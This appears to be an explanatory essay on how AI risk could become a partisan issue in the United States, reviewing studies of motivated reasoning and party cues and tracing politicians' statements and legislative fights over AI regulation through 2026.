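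The same study supports a simpler version of the theory. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Distrust can't easily explain this, because the question was what the numbers in the table indicated, and the answer doesn't depend on whether you believe the people who collected them. After the researchers controlled for participants' existing beliefs about the policy, the advantage was still 8.1 points. Those beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points.

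Those 8 points are among the best evidence for identity protection, but one weakness is that participants stated their position on the issue before they saw the table. Kahan made a similar complaint about a famous 1979 experiment on the death penalty, where people who had just declared a view may have felt bound to defend it. The effect also doesn't appear on every political topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire and colleagues, 2022), 1,114 Democrats and Republicans read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. The two parties did about equally well on all of them, although few topics divided Americans more bitterly at the time.

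### Do partisans move in opposite directions?

The political scientist Alexander Coppock reviewed a large body of survey experiments in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023) and found that an argument or fact about a political issue typically moved people a little towards its message. Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction by similar amounts. Researchers in these experiments gave the message to about half of their participants, chosen at random, and compared their opinions with everyone else's. If identity protection were strong, a good argument should instead have moved the people it suited and left the others where they were, or even pushed them away.

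The parallel movement Coppock found suggests that neither motives nor distrust made much difference to how people took these particular messages. The two readers in the invented example, by contrast, moved in the same direction but by very different amounts, 28 points and 5. But many of Coppock's messages did not come from a politician or anyone else whom one party had learned to despise, and he separates the effect of information from the effect of learning where one's group stands. His evidence therefore applies better to a factual article on AI than to the same article with Trump's or Amodei's name on it.

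A gap between the parties also persists when both shift by the same amount. If 75% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans think AI is moving too fast, and a report on runaway agents raises both figures by 4 points, the parties remain 25 points apart. Someone who looks only at the gap will wrongly conclude that the report persuaded nobody.

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, found that partisans generally moved towards the facts when corrected, though they accepted unwelcome corrections less fully than welcome ones. The study looked for a *backfire effect*, in which evidence against a belief makes people hold it more firmly. The idea became popular with journalists in the 2010s and seemed to make correcting anybody pointless. Wood and Porter told more than 10,000 participants that a politician, often from the participants' own party, had said something false,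 and gave them the correct facts. No correction backfired on any of the 52 issues where they thought it might.

Backfire may still happen occasionally, and the example of the lab head with a disappointing product shows that it can be rational. But because it is rare, fear of it is a poor reason to withhold accurate information about AI.

### What people say when the right answer pays

Some of the partisan difference in surveys comes from people expressing support for their party rather than reporting what they believe. John Bullock and colleagues tested for this "expressive responding" in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). They asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans usually answer differently, such as how the economy had done under a particular president, and offered some of them a small payment for each correct answer. The payment cut the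 gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller sum for answering "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%. Many people had apparently been choosing answers that favored their party when they knew those answers were wrong or didn't know the right ones.

But the payments may have made participants think harder as well as answer more honestly. Some may have believed the partisan answer until a dollar or two gave them a reason to doubt it. In that case the payments reduced motivated reasoning, and the experiment can't separate that effect from increased honesty. Either way, participants can't have held these beliefs very deeply if they gave them up for so little.

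Pollsters can't pay people for correct answers about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because nobody knows the answer yet. The method would work for settled facts, such as what AI agents did in a particular incident or how a Chinese model scored on a particular test. If payment narrowed the party gap on those questions, that would be a reason to discount some of the gap on the larger questions too.

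### Changing the order of the information

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found a way to test for motivated reasoning without knowing how much people trust a source. Bayes' rule combines pieces of evidence by multiplication, so a person who follows it should reach the same belief whichever piece comes first. But a partisan who wants her side to be right can filter an argument only if she knows which side it helps when she reads it. If she learns that afterwards, she has already read the argument fairly, so the order can affect what she ends up believing.

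The researchers asked 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans about six real ballot measures, such as a Colorado proposal for ranked-choice voting. Each measure had supporters and opponents among politicians in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show a participant either two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the measure, either before or after seeing the politicians' positions.

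Support was about 12 points higher when politicians from the participant's own party appeared to be in favour, compared with 5.5 points higher after reading a favourable argument. People also rated arguments as more persuasive when they already agreed with them. These two results are not enough to show partisan bias. Seeing the politicians' positions before the argument did not make their endorsement count for more. The estimated difference was slightly below zero, and the data rule out anything much above 1 point. People seem to have treated their party's view as useful information and then read the argument without distorting it.

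In a second experiment, with another 1,500 people and no mention of parties, the researchers told each participant to write an argument for or against a measure and offered a bonus for persuasive ones. This time the order mattered, because having a case to make changed how people took in the facts. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing for the measure ended up about 7 points more favourable to it than people arguing against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 points.

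The experiments had to use low-profile issues because people already know where the parties stand on prominent ones such as abortion. Participants also had no friends watching, and the method can't detect a motive that shaped someone's beliefs before the experiment began. Still, Little and Nunnari cautiously suggest that motivated reasoning may be worst among politicians and activists, who argue about politics all the time, rather than among ordinary voters. In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Williams defends a version of the theory that fits this result fairly well. He thinks party loyalty makes people act somewhat like press secretaries for their side, looking for reasons because they expect to have to give them.

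### Telling motive from distrust

The evidence still supports moderate identity protection. Americans misread some political data more often when the correct reading is unwelcome, by 8 or 9 points in the best study, and people who have a side to defend take in information unevenly. There is much weaker support for the claims that numerate partisans are the most biased and that corrections commonly backfire. When partisans distrust each other's experts or follow their own party's endorsements, they may be protecting their identity, but people who sincerely think their side has better judgment would do the same.

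For the lab head's warning, one good test would be to have him say the opposite to a different random group. Someone who distrusts him should discount his reassurances as well as his alarms. Someone protecting a group that dismisses the danger will find him untrustworthy only when he is alarmed. Keeping the invented numbers from before, and supposing that he must either warn or reassure, the three kinds of reader would end up here:

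| Reader, starting at 30% | After a warning | After a reassurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusts him throughout (0.9) | 58% | 11% |
| Distrusts him throughout (0.2) | 35% | 24% |
| Distrusts him only when he warns | 35% | 11% |

The last two readers respond the same way to a warning and differ only in how they respond to the reassurance, so a poll taken after the warning but before the reassurance could not distinguish them.

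A critic could still reply that the last reader has honest grounds for responding as she does. She may share David Sacks's suspicion of the companies' alarms and think the companies have no such reason to sound calm. Researchers would therefore need to ask people in advance how likely they think a lab head is to make each statement, and whether that would depend on the facts. They could also follow the ballot experiments and tell half the participants about the politics of the issue before the statement and the other half after it. If people discount the warning more than their stated view of the speaker justifies, and only when they know beforehand which party it helps, distrust will no longer explain the result.

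## How do party cues turn a new risk into a sign of group membership?

When a technology is new, a partisan usually doesn't know which party a warning about it helps, because neither party has a settled position and her friends have never argued about it.

People learn their party's position on a new risk in stages. Leaders of the two parties begin to disagree about the risk, and journalists report the disagreement. Supporters who follow politics closely notice who said what and adopt their own side's view. Less attentive supporters adopt it later, or never. Once enough people have done this, others may be able to guess how a person votes from their opinion on the risk.

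The process can stop at any stage. Party leaders may agree with each other, each party may be split internally, or news outlets may find the subject too dull to cover.

### Why attentive people divide first

The political scientist John Zaller explained how supporters learn their side's view in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his *receive-accept-sample* model, people receive a message if they come across it and understand it, which people who follow politics do more often. They accept it unless they notice that it conflicts with their political leanings. Noticing also takes knowledge, such as which party the speaker belongs to. When a pollster asks for their opinion, they sample the considerations they have accepted and answer from whatever comes to mind, rather than looking up a fixed answer.

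In a made-up example, Republican leaders make ten arguments for racing ahead on AI and Democratic leaders make ten for restraint. An attentive Republican hears eight of each. She knows which party each argument comes from, so she accepts six of the Republican ones and two of the Democratic ones. An inattentive Republican hears two of each, doesn't know which party they come from, and accepts one of each. If each answers a pollster based on whichever accepted argument happens to come to mind, the attentive one gives her party's answer 75% of the time and the inattentive one 50%. If Democrats behave the same way in reverse, the party gap is 50 percentage points among attentive people and zero among inattentive people.

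The model predicts that when leaders of both parties agree, attentive people will be the most united, because they hear the shared message most often. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. Early on, when most leaders of both parties backed the war, attentive people supported it more than inattentive people did, whatever their leanings. After the leaders split, attentive hawks and doves moved further apart than inattentive ones did.

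A poll that reports only the average views of Democrats and Republicans can therefore miss the start of a division. Reporting the party gap among people who follow AI news closely would help reveal it. A wide gap among them would not prove that they were copying their leaders, since attentive people may also be better at working out which policies fit their principles. Copying would be a more plausible explanation if the gap appeared soon after the leaders diverged.

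### What news of a divided country does

Journalists pass on what leaders say, and they also report that the public is divided. *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) finds that people who read or watch stories about this division come to see the public as more polarized. They dislike the division and move towards the middle on the issues, but they also come to dislike the other party more.

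A headline such as "Republicans and Democrats split over AI" might make people's opinions on AI more moderate while making people more likely to dislike each other for them. An issue can become a sign of group membership only when people both disagree about it and feel some hostility over it, and this kind of coverage seems to supply the hostility.

### How far people will follow their party

In the best-known demonstration of a party cue, *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version of the plan was more generous than any real American programme, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, plus food stamps, housing subsidies and college tuition. The other was harsher than any real programme, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of eighteen months. The report said that 95% of one party's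 House members supported the plan and only 10% of the other party's did, and Cohen varied which party was said to support it.

The 72 students whose answers he used were strong liberals or conservatives who felt strongly about welfare. They rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), with these average results:

| Plan and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
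| --- | --- | --- |
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals liked the harsh plan when Democrats backed it and disliked the generous plan when Republicans did. Conservatives did the opposite. When Cohen gave another group of liberals the plans without mentioning the parties, they preferred the generous one, by 4.75 to 3.31, so they could tell the plans apart. He also asked the students what had shaped their opinions. They put the details of the plan and their own philosophy of government near the top and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican at the bottom.

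In one experiment, 49 liberal students read about a job-training programme. Those who read that Democrats opposed it liked it less (3.67 against 4.97), and 71% of them wrote an editorial against it, while 76% of the others wrote one in favour. Both groups remembered about as many details and listed about as many thoughts, which suggests that the students who read of the Democrats' opposition had not simply skimmed the report for the party's name. But they were more likely to imagine that the programme led to menial labour, while the others were more likely to imagine good jobs. Something similar could easily happen with "slowing down AI", a vague phrase that could make one person picture a few extra safety tests and another picture foreign regulators shutting American laboratories.

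The experiments were small, though, and Cohen chose students who cared a lot about politics. A 95% to 10% split between the parties is an unusually clear signal. Tappin and colleagues pointed out that people in this type of experiment may follow their party for reasons other than protecting an identity.

People also use information about a policy when they have it. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock found that descriptions of a policy affected people's attitudes at least as much as party cues did. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) summarizes more recent work by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London. They found that clear information about a policy made people less dependent on party cues, but encouraging them to think harder about politics made no measurable difference.

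### Following a leader in either direction

Republicans who agree with a Republican leader may be following him, or they may simply share his principles. To tell which, a researcher needs a leader who has taken both liberal and conservative positions. In *Does Party Trump Ideology*, Barber and Pope (2018) used Donald Trump, who had done so on subjects such as abortion, guns, health care and the minimum wage.

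Researchers surveyed 1,300 Americans, randomly divided into three groups. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology*, an account from the researchers' university, one group gave its opinions with no mention of Trump. Before answering, the second group heard liberal positions he had taken, such as support for a minimum wage above $10, and the third heard conservative ones. Trump's liberal statements are *cross-cutting cues*, which are positions that depart from what people expect of the speaker's party.

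Many people moved towards whichever position they heard. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives were the most likely to do so. The result for conservatives is surprising, because they were more willing to back a liberal policy if Trump did. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking*, a follow-up, found that such cues had less effect on issues people cared about. Other politicians may also find it harder to move their supporters, because Trump's following is unusually devoted.

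The finding about people who know little seems to contradict Zaller, who expected attentive people to divide first. The explanation is probably how people get the cue. Outside experiments, inattentive people often never learn what a leader thinks. Here the researchers told them, and they had less knowledge and fewer settled views with which to resist. If so, a party gap on AI could start among people who follow the news, then widen quickly if a leader made the subject prominent enough to reach everyone else.

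### Do arguments still work once leaders have spoken?

In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus used survey experiments to test how the distance between the parties changes the effect of arguments on opinion. The experiments covered two issues, oil and gas drilling and a bill to give legal status to some young immigrants. Participants read arguments for and against, which earlier tests had shown to be strong or weak. Some read nothing about the parties. Others read that the parties leaned in different directions but were not far apart, with members of each on both sides. The rest read that the parties had these same leanings but were far apart and united internally.

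When people read nothing about the parties, or read that the parties were mildly divided, strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones. When they read that the parties were starkly divided, they mostly sided with their own party, even if its argument was weak and the other side's was strong, and they were more confident in the opinions they reached. The parties' positions were the same in the mild and stark versions, so the effect in this study came from how divided the parties looked.

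Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand reached a more hopeful result in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). They tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position to the message. The messages persuaded them about as much as they persuaded participants who had not been told the leader's position. Rand explains in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that people treated the cue and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combined them. In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly (2024) independently repeated the analysis and found that the result held up, though they did not run a new experiment.

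Suppose, as an invented example, that 50% of Republicans support safety tests for AI. A good argument on its own raises that to 54%, and Trump's opposition on its own lowers it to 40%. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's finding corresponds to 44% support among Republicans who encounter both, rather than the 40% we would expect if party loyalty made them ignore the argument. The argument still adds four points, but support is lower than it was at the start, and if Democrats moved the other way, the party gap has grown. Leaders can therefore make an issue partisan even when their supporters still respond to arguments.

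The later study deserves more weight on whether arguments still persuade people who have heard party cues, because it covered 24 issues and the earlier one covered two. But it doesn't quite refute the earlier study. A leader's position is a weaker signal than news that the two parties are far apart, and participants saw the leaders' positions without supporting arguments. Outside an experiment, a Republican who hears that Trump opposes a slowdown will also hear friendly commentators give reasons for that position all week.

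### When people divide without a leader

Sometimes people don't need a politician to tell them which side they are on. In 2008 few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Polls showed that people who knew something about it were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks, so many commentators expected the public to view it more favorably as it became familiar.

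In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), Kahan and colleagues tested whether learning about nanotechnology makes people favour it. The Cultural Cognition Project, which ran the study, reports a sample of 1,850 people. Those who read balanced information about risks and benefits did not all become more favourable. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) reports that people with pro-commerce values tended to conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks, while people with egalitarian or communitarian values tended to conclude the opposite. The earlier polls had misled commentators because people who already like new technology and trust business learn about it sooner.

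No party had taken a position on nanotechnology, so the participants must have filled in the missing facts from their existing views of industry. They may have been making an honest inference based on how much they trusted companies.

According to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, John Gastil, a communication scholar who worked on the study, said that once nanotechnology became prominent, attitudes toward it might divide as they had over nuclear power and climate change. Nanotechnology has since gone into many products without becoming a familiar party dispute. The participants' values were enough to divide them in an experiment, but leaders never took up the subject, and most people never had to decide what they thought.

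Kahan, Kathleen Hall Jamieson and colleagues later ran an experiment that deliberately gave political meaning to Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects (*Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus*, 2017). Americans who read neutral information about the virus did not divide by worldview. Those who read comparable information linking its spread to global warming divided along cultural lines in how they felt about the danger. Those who read information linking it to illegal immigration also divided, but the opposite side was more worried.

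Balanced information about nanotechnology divided people, but neutral information about Zika didn't, perhaps because nanotechnology is a commercial product and Zika is a disease spread by mosquitoes. AI is also a commercial product, made by very large companies, so some people may already hear the claim that it is dangerous as a complaint about business. The claim that the country must lead in AI is associated with patriotism and military strength. Either association could divide people by worldview even if politicians said nothing about AI.

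### Climate change

Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, suggest that Democratic politicians' calls for action on climate change helped make Republican voters sceptical of it. They analysed decades of American news coverage and found that Democratic politicians calling for action appeared in it much more often than Republican politicians expressing doubt. Increases in Democratic messages also tended to come before increases in scepticism among Republican voters. On this reading, many Republicans decided what to think about climate change by looking at which politicians they would be agreeing with. The usual account of how the issue became partisan puts more emphasis on Republican politicians and industry-funded sceptics teaching Republican voters to doubt the science.

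The order of events doesn't prove that Democratic speeches caused Republican doubts about climate change, since an approaching climate bill might have produced both. But if Merkley and Stecula are right that the speeches contributed to the doubts, an issue can become partisan while one party's leaders say very little. Prominent Democrats could make Republicans suspicious of the claim that AI is dangerous, even if no Republican leader denies it. Trump could likewise make Democrats suspicious of the claim that the country must lead in AI whenever he repeats it.

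AI resembles climate change in that the worst harms lie in the future, ordinary people can't check the forecasts, and the obvious remedies restrict private business. In both cases, opponents of restrictions also point out that China may not restrain itself, and this argument is stronger for AI. A country that cuts emissions alone pays for the cuts and gets only part of the benefit it wanted, but a country that slows AI alone may also give a rival a military advantage.

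Warnings about AI also come from different sources than warnings about climate change. Climate scientists reached a strong consensus while oil companies resisted it. AI experts disagree much more about the risk of catastrophe, and some of the loudest warnings come from the heads of the companies that build AI. A voter who distrusts business therefore can't simply believe the opposite of what industry leaders say, as she could with climate change. This may slow the parties' split over AI, or both sides may just find someone in the industry to distrust.

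### COVID-19

COVID-19 divided Americans within months, while climate change took decades to do so. In *Political identity and risk politics*, Raile, Haines and colleagues (2024) surveyed people, mostly in a single state, in April 2020, near the start of the pandemic, and again in September. Respondents' views of the risks matched the partisan news sources they used, and became firmer and more closely tied to party over the five months.

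The two parties disagreed about which threat was greatest, as well as about how dangerous the virus was. Democrats consistently saw the virus as the main threat, while Republicans quickly turned their attention to threats to their freedom and to the economy. People can choose between threats in the same way with AI. A Republican who doesn't want to agree with Democrats about AI can say that China is the bigger danger, without arguing that AI is harmless.

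The surveys can't show how much of the change came from leaders, since Republicans and Democrats also differed in where they lived and in how much they minded restrictions. Still, the speed of the change is evidence against a purely gradual explanation based on values, which presumably changed little between April and September. In the earlier experiment, both parties were about equally good at reading tables on masks and vaccines. This suggests that an issue can become bitterly partisan even if people aren't misreading data about it, and that cues and different news sources may be enough.

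COVID-19 also let people show which side they were on in a way that AI does not. Anyone in a shop could see who wore a mask, and the government's orders to wear one, close businesses and keep children at home made almost everybody take a position in front of their neighbours. Most proposed limits on AI would apply to only a handful of companies, and people can hold any view of runaway agents without their colleagues knowing. This may change if using AI, or refusing to, comes to look like a political choice.

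Even daily counts of cases and deaths did not bring the parties to agree about the pandemic. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe can't be checked against any such count, so facts will probably constrain opinion about AI less.

### Signs that an issue has become a badge

An opinion is a strong sign of someone's party only if members of one party are much more likely to hold it. In a group of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans that matched the AP-NORC poll, about 75 Democrats and 50 Republicans would say that AI is developing too fast. Someone who guessed that a person with this opinion was a Democrat would be right 60% of the time, so the opinion is a weak sign of party. If 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans held it, the same guess would be right 82% of the time.

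A revealing opinion is not yet a test of loyalty, because people must also notice what it reveals and care. These signs, taken together, would show that AI had reached that point:

- Leaders within each party mostly agree with one another about AI and disagree with the other party, in votes as well as in speeches.
- The party gap is widest among people who follow politics closely, and it grew after the leaders diverged.
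- Most people can say which party takes which position without being told.
- Supporters change their answers when their party's leader changes his, and give other reasons for it.
- People who accept the danger claim increasingly reject the race claim, and the reverse, although the two are compatible.
- A person's views on guns or climate change predict her view of AI much better than they used to.
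- People think less of a member of their own party who takes the other side on AI, and politicians who do so lose primaries, as Bob Inglis did over climate change.

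## Which leaders have said what about AI?

Americans who take their view of AI from their party have had little consistent guidance. In the early years, politicians from the two parties often agreed about AI. Since then, Republicans have argued with one another as well as with Democrats. The clearest party cue came in September 2026, when Trump called the claim that AI is dangerous a hoax and accused Democrats of promoting it.

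### When state lawmakers agreed

Congress passed little legislation on AI, so state legislators wrote many of the early rules. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in the winter of 2021–22. About 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. About 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Only about 2% of the legislators they emailed replied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

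The researchers also followed AI bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado to see what divided the parties. They identify four "partisan triggers": how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the bill falls into.

Idaho shows how much the definition of the problem can matter. In 2019 its legislators debated software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters of a bill to regulate the software argued that it could hide racial bias, and opponents denied that this bias existed. The Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias but kept the requirement that the public be able to inspect it. The heavily Republican legislature passed the bill unanimously.

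A 2019 Illinois law required employers to tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Both parties supported it. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied on AI alone to choose interviewees to report the applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions. The amendment introduced a different policy tool, but it also brought race into the debate, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the opposition.

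Two Colorado bills on AI differed in who testified and what they regulated. In 2021 ten insurance associations opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year six academics supported limits on facial recognition by police and schools, and that bill won Republican votes, some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may have helped. Republicans may also dislike government surveillance more than they dislike insurers' algorithms.

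None of these bills dealt with runaway AI or China. Still, the cases suggest that politicians find it easier to cooperate on a problem that seems new, such as software nobody can explain, than on one the parties have fought over for decades. The researchers use the term "subsystem shopping" for deliberately looking for policy areas where cooperation is easier. They expect this to become harder as lobbyists organize and legislators move from requiring disclosure to imposing stricter rules.

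Local politicians also disagreed more about remedies than about risks. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, so the party gap halved, from 32 points to 16. Officials from the two parties had similar expectations of what AI would do but disagreed about how much the government should do about it, as Democrats and Republicans do on most subjects.

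### How both parties came to the race claim

Technology executives were promoting the idea of an AI race with China well before most voters had heard of it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing the race to 2017, when China's government announced its aim to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project, run like a secret weapons program, to build human-level AI, and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that restricting American companies would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

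Officials in both parties have adopted the claim that the United States must lead in AI. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. In 2022 Joe Biden's administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and David Sacks defended the decision by citing a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 begins by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It proposes removing regulations, speeding up construction of data centres (the warehouses of computers that AI runs on) and discouraging state AI laws.

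Biden and Trump both said that America must beat China in AI, but they drew very different policies from that claim. Biden's officials tried to keep powerful chips out of China. Trump's administration wanted as much of the world as possible to use American technology, and in December 2025 it agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A voter who heard only the claim about beating China could not have told which party the speaker belonged to.

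Some people also argued against AI safety rules by saying that the country must lead in AI. In 2024, California legislators considered a bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that the bill would let China take the lead in AI.

Transformer argues that the race with China is overstated, partly because the Chinese government's main AI plan is about using AI across the economy and doesn't mention human-level AI. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, so it also has a stake in the argument. Its history of who promoted the claim is useful but doesn't show that the claim is false, since executives can profit from a true claim.

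### The fight over state laws

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into Trump's budget bill. The industry argued for *preemption* (federal law overriding state law) because fifty sets of rules, it said, would slow American companies down and help China. After the House passed the bill, many Republicans revolted against the ban.

Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a broad revolt against the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a far-right congresswoman from Georgia, said she would have voted against the bill if she had known the ban was in it. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was one of the first to demand the ban's removal. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, joined 16 other Republican governors in a letter to congressional leaders that praised Trump's vision of American dominance in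 AI but rejected the ban. Senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas negotiated a five-year version, but it failed after former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin exaggerates the agreement, since Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to fail. Many of the rebels were also defending child safety laws and the rights of states, and a senator could share those concerns without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. But the vote shows that Republican politicians were willing to oppose the administration on AI.

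In November 2025 Trump and his allies in Congress tried again to ban state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. Demand Progress, a group campaigning against the ban, complained in its press release *Poll* that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had avoided taking a position. In December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. That same month Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, proposed an AI bill of rights for his state.

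A bipartisan bill has fared little better so far. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would preempt state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of the largest models. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month, and Lau and colleagues note that she may go ahead without him.

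Some Republicans want the states to keep more power than Obernolte's version would allow. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law at the beginning of December.

### Trump calls the danger a hoax

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote six social media posts about AI. According to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he said the idea of AI destroying humanity was "no different from" his two impeachments and the investigation into Russian help for his 2016 campaign. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* adds that he blamed Democrats for spreading the idea and compared it to the "Global Warming Scam".

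This is a much stronger party cue than an argument about China. Republicans and Democrats had already taken sides on everything in Trump's list, so a supporter who knew nothing about AI could tell which side to take. Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that America already had one. Asking for other safeguards can therefore seem like an insult to him.

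Other Republican leaders then took similar positions. Vice President JD Vance also rejected tighter controls. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that Speaker Johnson said Trump used "hoax" to mean only that people would not all be dead in ten years. Johnson wanted companies rather than Congress to police safety.

Trump softened his position on AI regulation after his party lost the midterm elections. He told the TV programme *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, so long as they didn't leave America far behind China (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). Reports differ on a key word in his speech in Shenzhen on 19 November. Hürriyet Daily News reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation, while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle'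 AI industry* uses "robust". Supporters could take "globalist" to mean that he objected only to foreign interference, but would take "robust" to mean that he objected to any strict rules.

### Who makes the danger claim

The day after Trump's posts, Bernie Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Sanders is an independent senator on the left who works with the Democrats, and Bannon is a nationalist on the Trumpist right. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for controls on AI, organized the event. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports an audience of nearly 300.

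Sanders said AI might surpass human intelligence and escape control. He promised a bill to ban such "superintelligent" AI permanently and asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president to pause advanced development. Bannon told the audience "we're not doomers" and attacked the arrogance and power of technology leaders. He wanted Chinese nationals out of American laboratories. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon also wanted all American AI sealed off from the Chinese Communist Party.

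They agreed that AI companies have too much power, but they would struggle to write a law together. A treaty to pause AI requires American officials to negotiate with China, and Bannon wants to cut China off. Bannon gave Republicans a reason to distrust AI companies without asking them to give up the claim that the country must lead in AI.

Two Democratic senators joined Sanders. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules and mandatory tests. He said this should not be a partisan issue, but Common Dreams quotes him accusing Trump of an implicit deal to give technology donors a free hand. Republicans who like Trump would probably remember that accusation.

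Besides supporting states' rights, Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would require developers of the most advanced AI to submit to government evaluation. Pope Leo XIV, the first American pope, has also warned about AI, from outside party politics. In May 2025 he told his cardinals that AI raised new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour, a broader and milder concern than extinction.

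The heads of AI companies are the most surprising members of the coalition. Altman promoted the race claim in 2017, but Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he has since written that no competitive pressure on America should justify recklessness. He also wanted the government to help with international coordination. Elon Musk, a leading Republican donor, supported a slowdown too. But Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed with Trump that people were too alarmed.

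### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of *super PACs*, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, opposed each other over AI regulation. Public First, which is funded partly by Amodei and other safety advocates, spent more than $63 million supporting candidates who favoured stricter rules. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million promoting light national regulation.

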